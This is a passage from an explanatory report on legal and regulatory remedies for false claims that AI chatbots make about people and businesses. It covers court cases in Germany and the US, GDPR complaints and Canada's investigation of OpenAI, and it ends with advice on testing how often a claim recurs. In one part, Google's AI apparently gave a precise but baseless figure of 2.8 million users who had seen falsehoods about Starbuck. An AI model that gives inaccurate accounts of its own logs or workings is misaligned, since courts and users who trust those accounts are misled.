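Frankfurt's regional court had ruled earlier, on 10 September 2025, on an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The overview said that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body. Plastic surgeons complained that the operation cuts only ligaments and that the error would frighten off patients. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges refused an injunction because the bullet points that followed explained the procedure correctly. But the judges thought a false overview could be an unlawful obstruction under competition law, given Google's dominance in search, and they doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over the content.

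The Frankfurt and Munich rulings are fairly consistent. A correct explanation can make up for a misleading phrase if it appears in the overview itself, where readers are likely to see both, but not if it appears only on a linked page.

Two weeks after the Frankfurt decision, on 23 September 2025, a court in Hamburg ruled on an easier case, a single public post. xAI's chatbot Grok had used its public X account to post a false statement about the funding of Campact, a German campaigning association. The court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to spread the statement through that account. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges applied ordinary press law and held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on an account it runs. They saw no sign that users discount a factual claim because a chatbot wrote it, and thought users would, if anything,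 give it more credit because Grok described its own statements as fact-based. xAI had the burden of proving the statement true but submitted nothing.

Google says it will appeal the Munich ruling, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes a spokesperson who said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". No outcome appears to have been reported since. The injunction took effect without waiting for an appeal, as interim orders in Germany do.

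### What an American plaintiff has to prove

American courts are much more reluctant to ban speech. They have traditionally treated injunctions against libel as unconstitutional prior restraints, although a growing number will forbid someone to repeat a statement that a full trial has found defamatory. The main remedy is money, and to get it a plaintiff must generally show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted.

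Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper that circulates, so publication is easy to show. A plaintiff suing over a private chat answer has to find someone who read it.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and got a false answer that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim, did not believe it and never printed it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors.

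Walters also failed on fault and damages. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. The Georgia court ruled that a general awareness of errors was not enough, and that nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. Walters had suffered no loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, as Georgia law requires.

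In a case like this, the court applies the law to the reader who did the least harm, because the journalist was careful and told Walters what had happened. The roofing firm would be hurt most by a homeowner who believes the claim and hires someone else, and the firm's owner may never learn that person's name.

### Starbuck's 2.8 million users

Robby Starbuck, an activist who earlier complained about Meta's AI, is also suing Google. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether he could possibly win, so the court did not decide in this ruling what Google had done.

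Starbuck bases the suit on 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They contained false claims that he had, among other things, committed sexual assault, pretended to have served in the military, and shot a man in the leg. Outputs from four different dates included the claim that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

To show publication, Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two unnamed people approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleges that Google's AI produced false statements about him for 2,843,917 users.

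That number comes from Google's AI, which Starbuck says "admitted" it. Google pointed out that most of the complaint is about how unreliable the AI is on the subject of Starbuck, yet here he wants the court to believe it. The judge answered that rejecting the figure would mean assuming, in Google's favour, that the AI's statements were never true. She said it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted correctly, and had not been manipulated into giving the answer. She inferred from the figure that somebody other than Starbuck had probably seen the 22 outputs.

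The number is nearly useless as a measurement, because a chatbot ordinarily cannot search its provider's logs and language models easily produce exact-looking figures. Even if it were accurate, it would count people who received some falsehood about Starbuck, not necessarily any of the 22. The judge noted that proving receipt may be difficult. If a reliable figure exists, it is in Google's logs, and Starbuck can now ask for that kind of evidence.

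Fault is harder for Starbuck to prove than for most people. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so he must prove what American law calls actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Because a company has no state of mind of its own, he must prove this about the people at Google responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that usually means a reporter or an editor, but no Google employee read the outputs about Starbuck before users did.

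Starbuck responds that Google had been told about the false statements. He posted about false statements by Bard, Gemini's predecessor, in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. The judge thought it possible that the letters had identified the same claims, that they had reached the people who police the AI's answers, and that those people could have acted but did not. If he can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice.

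The court did not know what was in the letters because neither side had supplied them, and their contents could matter a lot at trial. A letter complaining of the January 6 claim would not have alerted Google to a later false claim about a shooting. A letter saying only that Gemini kept making false claims about Starbuck would have given Google a general warning, which is close to what the Georgia court found insufficient in Walters' case.

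On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of actual harm. The judge found that his account of emotional distress, including fear of an attack on his family, was enough for now under that law. Because a roofing company can't feel distress, it would need to show lost business or a damaged reputation.

### Wolf River and the contractor's credit report

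Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor, has a stronger case than Walters or Starbuck on publication and loss, because its cancelled contracts help to show both. Its case against Google returned from federal court to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. The move did not decide whether Google is liable.

Proving fault may be the main difficulty. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a corporation suing the media over a matter of legitimate public interest must prove actual malice. Google might argue that the rule protects it too, though that would be slightly at odds with its description elsewhere of its overviews as a way of displaying other people's web content.

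If Wolf River has to prove actual malice, its most useful evidence may be the second false claim, which appeared after Google's quick fix. The two claims were similar enough that Google can hardly say it had no warning. But a company that tried to fix an error and failed does not look very reckless.

The closest American precedent for the roofing firm may be a case that began in 1976, when the credit-reporting agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss Builders, a construction contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former employee of the contractor had filed. The contractor's president asked for a correction and for the names of the recipients. The agency sent all five a correction about a week later but refused to name them. A jury awarded the contractor $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

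The Supreme Court upheld the award in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). The confidential report to five subscribers was not a matter of public concern, so the contractor could recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. An AI provider that stresses how private its answers are might therefore weaken its own defense. The provider could reply that homeowners generally have an interest in knowing about fraudulent roofers, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

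### Liability for failing to block a claim after notice

Starbuck's argument about the letters resembles a proposal by Eugene Volokh, an American free-speech scholar, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Volokh argues that a provider should be open to liability if someone reports a specific false and defamatory claim by its system and the provider does not take reasonable steps to block it. Copyright law has a similar arrangement called notice and takedown. An AI system has no post to take down, so the equivalent is notice and blocking.

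For the roofing firm, it would work like this:

1. The owner sends the provider the output about the fine and explains why it is false.
2. The provider checks the claim.
3. If it cannot support the claim, it takes reasonable steps to keep the claim out of future answers.
4. If it does nothing and the claim reaches another homeowner, the owner can sue, and the notice helps to prove fault.

The proposal's great advantage is that providers don't have to foresee every falsehood. In Walters' case, the Georgia court objected that nobody at OpenAI could have known about the particular output, but that objection no longer applies once the subject has sent the company a copy. The proposal also gives a private person some leverage without an injunction. But it does nothing about the first homeowner, who read the claim before the notice arrived. Some harm will also continue because a filter cannot catch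 every rewording, which is why Volokh asks only for reasonable steps.

Section 230, a federal statute, protects internet companies from most liability for information that others provide. Volokh argues that it should not cover words that an AI system itself generates. In its motion against Starbuck, Google did not rely on Section 230 and assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory, so the Delaware ruling did not decide either question.

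The main objection is that people will use notices to suppress the truth. Suppose a court really did fine the roofing firm. The owner could still write to the provider and call the claim false. Keeping the claim would expose the provider to a lawsuit, but blocking it would not, because the only people harmed would be homeowners who never find out about the fine. A federal appeals court raised this concern about ordinary websites in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), warning that liability after notice would lead companies to delete messages whether or not they were defamatory.

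A purely commercial provider would block every claim that anyone complained about. Suppose that defending a lawsuit costs roughly $200,000 and that about one in a thousand rejected notices leads to one. Each rejection then has an expected cost of $200, not counting the cost of investigating the complaint, while one more sentence in an answer about a roofer earns the provider almost nothing.

Volokh has documented people sending Google forged court orders, and genuine orders obtained through sham lawsuits, to get unflattering pages removed from its search results. People willing to forge a court order would probably also make false claims on an online form.

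In principle, a notice would only start an inquiry, and a provider that kept a true claim would win the lawsuit, but it would still have to pay its lawyers. The Delaware ruling makes this problem worse, because if letters of unknown content are enough to get a case past a motion to dismiss, a provider has reason to take even vague notices seriously. The easiest response to a vague notice is to stop saying anything bad about the person.

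A better answer builds on the Munich judges' observation that a search company can compare an overview with the pages it cites. If no page supports the accusation, blocking it loses very little, because the system had no basis for it. The Verlagshaus24 overviews would have failed this check within minutes. If the provider finds a court record of the fine, it should keep the claim and link to the record, and the owner would have to show that the record is wrong or concerns another firm. A claim that the model learned in training would be harder to check, as there might be no cited page, but the provider could still search for a page that supports it.

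The Munich order includes an example of the difficult cases that lie in between. Google may no longer say that the publisher fails to unlock digital content that customers have paid for. Google could not prove the statement, but it submitted reviews from customers who complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. Some of those customers may well have been telling the truth. The order does not stop Google from linking to their reviews, and Google might be allowed to attribute the complaints to reviewers instead of stating them as fact. But a provider facing a €250,000 fine for getting the wording wrong may prefer to leave the complaints out altogether.

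Notice and blocking seems worth having for unsupported accusations, which include many of the worst fabrications. For accusations with some support, a notice should oblige the provider to investigate and perhaps to attribute the claim, but not to drop it. A notice should have to identify the claim, include the output and give a reason for thinking the claim is false, with a penalty for knowingly lying. These requirements wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, but they would make a bogus complaint about a true claim more work than typing a name into a form.

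## What data protection law requires when an AI system is wrong about a person

Suing over a false AI claim takes money and, in America, usually proof of fault, but a complaint to a data protection regulator is free and requires no proof of fault or harm. Europe's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Its text covers two of the four possible duties, stopping a claim and telling its recipients, but no European regulator appears to have ordered an AI company to correct a particular false claim.

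### The rules on inaccurate data

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable living person. The information doesn't have to be true, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, having regard to the purpose for which they use the data. This applies even if nobody complains.
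- Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified without undue delay, and incomplete data completed.
- Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, for example that the company processed the data unlawfully. Freedom of expression and information can override it.
- Article 19 requires a company that has rectified, erased or restricted data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the company must also say who the recipients are.

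Article 18 also lets someone who disputes the accuracy of data about them require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks. For an AI provider, this would presumably mean blocking the claim until the check is finished.

Because Article 5 refers to purpose, providers might argue that an invented conviction is accurate enough if the chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text and the company warns users about errors. A taskforce of European regulators rejected the part about warnings in 2024. It found that telling users that ChatGPT makes things up is useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reported. The Georgia court in Walters' case, by contrast, counted such warnings in OpenAI's favour.

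Article 19 comes closer than any press code to requiring a company to tell the recipients of an AI answer that it has been corrected. A recipient is anyone to whom the company discloses the data, which seems to include a user who asks about a neighbour. Dun & Bradstreet could have told its five subscribers quickly, though it would also have had to name them. A chatbot provider would have to search its logs for every wording of the claim. Naming the recipients would also be much more awkward, because a user who privately asked whether her neighbour had a criminal record would probably not want him to find out.

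The article's duty to notify starts only once the provider has rectified, erased or restricted data. If a model invents a criminal conviction once and never repeats it, the provider may argue that it had nothing to rectify and so has no duty to notify anyone. No regulator seems to have decided whether that argument is valid.

### Why the roofing firm cannot use these rights

The GDPR protects people, and its preamble expressly excludes data about companies, including their names and contact details. The roofing firm therefore has no right to rectification if an assistant says that a court fined it for fraud. Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers would not have that right either.

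The owner has a stronger case if the answer also says that the owner committed the fraud, because that is a statement about a person. The same is true if the firm is not a separate legal entity, since information about a sole trader's business is usually information about the trader. In *Schecke* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that even a company can claim data protection insofar as its official name identifies a person. A false claim about "Miller Roofing" may therefore be open to correction when the same claim about "Summit Roofing" is not, even if both firms would lose as much business.

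### The wrong birthday

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, who had asked OpenAI to rectify or erase it. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune that he was the complainant (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024).

OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but that would also block everything else about him. noyb asked the regulator to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, make the company disclose the data it held on Schrems and bring its processing into line with the law, and fine it.

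A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a good test case because nobody can dispute the correct date. "Rectify" can also be an odd word here. If ChatGPT was generating a new guess each time, like the model that Kalai and colleagues asked for a birthday, there was no stored wrong date for OpenAI to replace. OpenAI would have had to supply the right date or get the model to answer "I don't know".

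The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement, then concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, on 20 January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in December 2025.

### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were false, but Trondheim is his home town and he does have three sons, which would have made the story more believable to anyone who knew him.

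Holmen contacted OpenAI and got a template reply. In a complaint to the Norwegian regulator dated 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) asked it to:

- order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, meaning train it further, so that it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- restrict OpenAI's processing of his data during the investigation;
- fine OpenAI.

The heading above the request for a restriction also mentions notifying all recipients of the output, but the text below it does not pursue this. That is a pity, because Holmen's case illustrates the problem of unknown recipients. He asked the question himself, so he is the only person known to have received the claim. He could presumably delete that conversation from his account, but he has no way to find out whether a colleague or neighbour got the same story.

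The complaint relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5, not on the right to rectification in Article 16. A Polish complaint against OpenAI, which Olejnik makes public in *OpenAI GDPR Complaint*, does invoke Article 16.

By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people and had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that the false data may still be in the system, partly because OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default. noyb holds that hiding a falsehood is not enough because the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as well as data it shares, but whether that is right depends on what a model contains.

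### Waiting for Ireland

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has that base. OpenAI's base is in Dublin. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by complaining only about the American company, arguing that the Dublin office had few staff, most of them in sales, and made no real decisions about the model. The attempt failed, and by June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge of the case. In November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

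Correction does not seem to be a priority for Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Its report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification.

In April 2023 the Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to put a tool on its website by 30 April through which people in Italy could have false information about them in ChatGPT's answers corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. On 28 April, OpenAI replied that it had built a form for objections and deletions but was still researching rectification, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). In the meantime, people could use the same form or send an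 email.

That 2024 decision fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had failed to report a data breach, trained without first establishing a legal basis, provided a poor privacy notice, lacked age checks and failed to run an earlier information campaign as ordered. The decision did not penalise it for false answers.

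On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's entire decision for lack of jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and nearly nine months before it decided. The judge held that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were already over, and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The Garante relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where Europe's regulators coordinate, which says that the question of a changed base arises "mainly" with continuing violations, but that wording does not exclude violations that are over. The judge also objected that the distinction would make a regulator's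 jurisdiction depend on how it classified each violation, which is often debatable. Because she decided the case on this point, she did not examine OpenAI's nine other grounds or rule on whether OpenAI broke the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) suggests that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator's authority comes from OpenAI's Dublin base, which did not exist at the time. The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle this, the paper suggests. The gap is less serious for correction, because the Irish regulator has authority over false claims that ChatGPT makes today. But a person in Rome or Trondheim now has to wait for that regulator to act.

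### What Canada's regulators found

The most detailed official account of how OpenAI handles corrections is the *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published on 6 May 2026 by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The regulators interviewed OpenAI's staff and, between November 2023 and May 2024, tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users would. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI has since retired.

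Canadian federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. A wedding speech can tolerate more errors than an assessment of a job applicant, but ChatGPT serves both purposes, so the regulators reasoned that users must be able to judge how far to trust it. OpenAI had given them little to go on:

- OpenAI had never measured how accurate ChatGPT was about people in general. When the regulators asked for figures, it pointed to an outside study of how well models summarise documents.
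- The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answers.
- GPT-3.5 never gave sources, and GPT-4 did so only when it searched the web.
- In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a research project, and it repeated this when the tester asked it to confirm.

Three of the four regulators found violations of their accuracy rules. Quebec's regulator did not, because accuracy rules there apply only to information used to make a decision about someone.

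OpenAI has since reported better results. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote biographies, its hallucination rate was 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without. But those biographies were of notable people, not ordinary people. In an earlier OpenAI test of facts about people, several models averaged only 41% accuracy without web access.

As OpenAI described it to the regulators, a request for correction goes through these steps:

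1. The person writes in through a web portal or by email, with details of the error and, where possible, a link to the conversation.
2. OpenAI checks that the information really concerns the person making the request.
3. It checks whether the model produces the claim.
4. It decides case by case what to do, taking into account whether the person is a public figure, which generally means having a Wikipedia page.
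5. If the claim is false, it may try to fine-tune the model. If that is not possible, it puts the person's name or other identifying details on a blocklist, and ChatGPT stops answering questions about them.

The regulators accepted that blocking may sometimes be the only option, since nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce a particular falsehood again. Their main objection was that OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks anything if it cannot establish that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often difficult with a common name. OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happens. The regulators concluded that people had not been able to have their information corrected as the law requires.

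During the investigation, OpenAI added two tools. One can make ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The other, which Schrems had wanted, can block a single false detail about a public figure instead of all information about them. The federal commissioner considered this an adequate mechanism and declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved".

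That seems generous, because the regulators did not test the current models and the new tools don't obviously help someone whose identity OpenAI cannot verify. A web search probably helps in a case like Holmen's, where the model made up a story that no web page supports. It could make matters worse in a case like the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac's, where the mix-up came from search results. OpenAI also described the precise block as a tool for public figures. A self-employed roofer who asked for a correction might instead end up on the blocklist, and the assistant would then refuse to discuss the roofer with potential customers.

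OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further measures. Within six months, it would make the personal data that users can export easier to read, tell users how to challenge the data's completeness or accuracy, report on how it stores old training data, and test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It also agreed to publish a blog post linking to an article on whether ChatGPT tells the truth. None of these measures would improve the correction of false answers. The regulators had recommended that OpenAI measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, display the result, and mark facts for which it has no source. The federal commissioner can recommend these measures but cannot order them.

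The six months ended on 6 November 2026, but it is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI met the deadline. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI must prove compliance in quarterly reports to the regulators, but it has not promised to publish them. Users can at least request an export and see whether they can read it.

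### Whether a model contains personal data

noyb's objection to blocking assumes that the false information is somewhere inside the model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data at all. It stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, and no fragment tells anyone anything about a particular person. On this view, the GDPR still applies to the training and to the answers. Someone can therefore demand that a company rectify what its chatbot says about them, but not that it change the model.

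The European Data Protection Board took a less categorical position in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data it was trained on, by analysing the model or asking it questions. Regulators have to assess each model individually.

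Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an infringing copy. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court that would later rule on the Verlagshaus24 overviews found that OpenAI's models contained certain song lyrics, because simple prompts produced them almost word for word. Neither court was applying data protection law, but the Munich court's reasoning that text is in a model if ordinary questions reliably produce it is close to the Board's test.

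If only the outputs are personal data, a provider can meet its duty to correct them by using a filter, a web search or anything else that makes the answers right, and outsiders can check the result by asking questions. If the model contains the data, a filter only hides the error, and the provider may have to change the weights. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot remove a single item from a trained model, because training spreads the item's influence across billions of weights without recording where. Retraining a whole model to correct one birthday would be unreasonable, and Article 5 requires only reasonable steps. But a company that has to retrain anyway could reasonably be expected to leave the false item out of the next model.

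The dispute matters less for invented claims than either side suggests. Presumably no document in the training data said that Holmen had killed his sons. The model may have contained his home town and the number of his children, both correct, but it added a crime that never happened. There was no false record to rectify, so a right that covered only stored data would not have covered the worst part of the answer. Holmen needs a right to accurate outputs, which even the Hamburg commissioner accepts.

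The contents of the model matter more when it learned the falsehood from its training data, and most of all when the developer lets anyone download the weights. People who run their own copies can leave out the developer's filters, so only a correction made in the weights would be sure to apply. Even that would not change copies people had already downloaded.

A right that covers only outputs has a weakness too. In Canada, OpenAI argued that privacy law does not apply to answers that users generate for personal and domestic purposes. If that were right and models contained no personal data either, nobody would have a right to correct false claims made about them in a private chat. The Canadian regulators went ahead regardless. The GDPR also exempts purely personal and household activities but, according to its preamble, still applies to companies that provide the means for them. It therefore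 probably exempts a homeowner who asks ChatGPT about a roofer, but not OpenAI.

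## Checking a complaint and measuring how often the claim recurs

Whether the owner of the roofing firm relies on defamation or data protection law, someone at the provider has to check that the system made the claim and that it is false, and find out how often other users get it.

### What a complaint should contain

A good complaint includes the full output, the exact question, any earlier messages in the conversation, the date, the product, and whether memory and web search were on. A link to the conversation is better than a copy because the provider can use it to find its own record. That record may include the model version and the pages the search found. Those details often show where the claim came from.

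The owner will rarely have any of this. The customer who mentioned the fine may have kept a screenshot of four lines, or nothing. Screenshots are easy to forge. One complainant, in a forum post called *Video & Screenshot Evidence*, described filming a Google search with an atomic clock on the screen to prove the date, but the roofer cannot film an answer that somebody else got last week.

The provider can check a screenshot against its log if the conversation still exists. By default, Gemini deletes a user's chats after 18 months, but it keeps temporary chats for only 72 hours, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft also keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, and users can delete them sooner. A provider should therefore preserve the conversation as soon as it receives a complaint, before disputing it.

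Without a log entry, the provider can still ask its system the same question, but a few attempts can easily miss the claim. If 3% of answers contain it, an employee who asks 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing it (0.97^20). OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it checks whether its model produces the claim, but didn't say how many times it tries. A provider shouldn't reject a screenshot just because the claim didn't reappear in a handful of attempts.

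An assistant's own account of what it told other people cannot replace a log. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, which is another reason to doubt the 2.8 million figure in Starbuck's lawsuit.

### The forms that providers offer

The main providers all accept complaints about answers, but in quite different ways:

- OpenAI has a privacy request for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers, which people without an account can also use. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they must supply links to specific chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. A separate form, OpenAI's *Report Content*, covers illegal material and asks which law it breaks.
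- Google has a "Report legal issue" option in a menu under each Gemini answer, as Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains. People with correction rights under laws such as the GDPR can also make a request through its Help Center.
- Anthropic asks for a name, an email address, the prompt, any web addresses, and screenshots or details of the answer. Its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, promises "a reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate personal data but warns that this may not always be possible.
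- Microsoft puts a flag icon under each Copilot answer for reporting concerns.
- Meta has a privacy form with a single option, for concerns about personal information in an AI answer. It takes prompts and screenshots, according to All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*. The route to it through Facebook's menus is nine steps and three pop-ups long, by the count of Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*.

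Only the person who received the answer can use the button under it, and that person usually doesn't know that the claim is false. The firm's owner, who does know, has to complain another way. The privacy forms are open to people who never saw the original answer, but they are for personal data, and a fine imposed on a company may not qualify. The owner's best option at OpenAI is probably the form for illegal content, where the owner would have to explain how defamation law applies to the claim.

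There is little evidence on how providers handle such complaints. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 1,066, with an average response time under 72 hours. However, the figures do not separate complaints about ChatGPT's answers from requests to correct a user's own account details, which are much easier to grant.

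A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had a less favorable result. In September 2025, its researchers used OpenAI's content form to report 20 answers about self-harm and eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it answered. The test was small and used one account, and none of the reports concerned a false claim about a person. But adding a reference number to every reply would be a simple improvement.

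### Who has to show that the claim is false

OpenAI assesses accuracy from what the complainant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions. This helps someone who was acquitted and can send the decision, but courts don't issue documents confirming that they never fined a particular roofer. The owner could search the local court's records, but a claim that mentions only "a court" could refer to any court in the country.

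Dividing the work would be fairer. The owner should explain why the claim is false, and the provider should then have to find a source or stop making the claim, much as the Munich court made Google prove the serious accusations. The provider is better placed to search because it made the claim and already has the search tools.

Some true accusations would fail this test, because many court records are not online and the model may have learned about a real fine from a page that has since disappeared. Homeowners would then lose accurate information. But nobody, including the provider, could tell these accusations from invented ones, and the provider can restore a claim if it later finds the record.

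### Complaints about true statements

Volokh documented that some people forged court orders to hide the truth. Search engines have a longer record of handling removal requests. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask Google to remove certain results from searches for their names. In roughly the first three and a half years, they asked it to remove about 2.4 million web addresses, and Google removed 43% of those it had assessed.

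Google's refusals show that a large company won't necessarily grant every request to avoid trouble, which is mildly encouraging for a system of notices about AI claims. However, an AI provider might have more to fear from an American defamation suit than Google had from refusing a delisting request. The refusals also don't measure how many requests were dishonest, because the right to delisting covers information that is true but out of date.

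Online reviews are a more worrying comparison. PPC Land reported in August 2025 that German businesses were systematically using the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to delete critical reviews. In April 2026 it reported that Google Maps had begun showing the number of removed reviews in Germany. A customer looking at a roofer with 40 glowing reviews can now consider how many others were removed.

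An assistant can't easily copy this. A note saying that it had withheld an accusation about the roofing firm would make homeowners suspicious, even if the accusation was invented. An outside auditor would be a better safeguard, rechecking a random sample of the complaints the provider accepted. If many of the blocked claims turned out to be true, the provider would need to ask for better evidence.

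### Deciding what counts as the same claim

Before testing, the provider should write the claim down as a proposition, such as "a court fined the firm for fraud", and decide which sentences count. Searching for the words "fined" and "fraud" would both miss real cases and catch harmless ones:

| Sentence in an output | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| "In 2023 a judge ordered the company to pay a penalty for deceiving customers." | Yes, although it uses neither word |
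| "Some reviewers mention that a court fined the firm for fraud." | Yes, since it still passes on the claim |
| "I found no record that the firm was ever fined for fraud." | No, it denies the claim |
| "The owner went to prison for theft." | No, but record it as a new accusation |
| "Several customers complained about delays." | No |

A narrow definition of the claim makes the provider look good because it misses later variants, such as those James Keene alleges in his lawsuit. A very broad definition, such as anything negative about the firm, would count true complaints as errors. The provider should settle the definition before it sees the results, so that it can't exclude unfavorable answers one by one.

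### Building a set of questions

The recurrence rate is the share of answers that contain the claim when the system is asked a defined set of questions, so it depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Most should be neutral questions that customers would ask, such as "Is this firm any good?" or "Who should I hire to fix my roof?" A smaller group should be leading questions, such as "Was this firm fined for fraud?", because worried customers ask those too.

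The examples in *OP-Bench* are useful models for leading probes. In one, the user states a false statistic and adds, "I've heard. Is that accurate?" In another, the user asks whether the assistant remembers them studying in Germany, though its memory has no record of this. For the roofing example, the probes would be "I've heard a court fined them. Is that accurate?" and "Remember when you told me about their fine?"

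The set should also vary the firm's name (with and without "Ltd" or the town, and with a common misspelling) and cover each product and each language its customers use. It should be run with web search on and off, since a claim that appears only with search on probably comes from a web page or from mixing up two pages.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when its overall accuracy stays almost the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put reworded questions to 13 models with randomness turned off. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wordings and 38.4% when they took its most common result across wordings, because gains and losses on individual questions cancelled out. Its results differed between wordings on 30% of the questions, for example a correct answer to one wording and a wrong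 answer or a refusal to another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, across six wordings of each multiple-choice question, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions on average.

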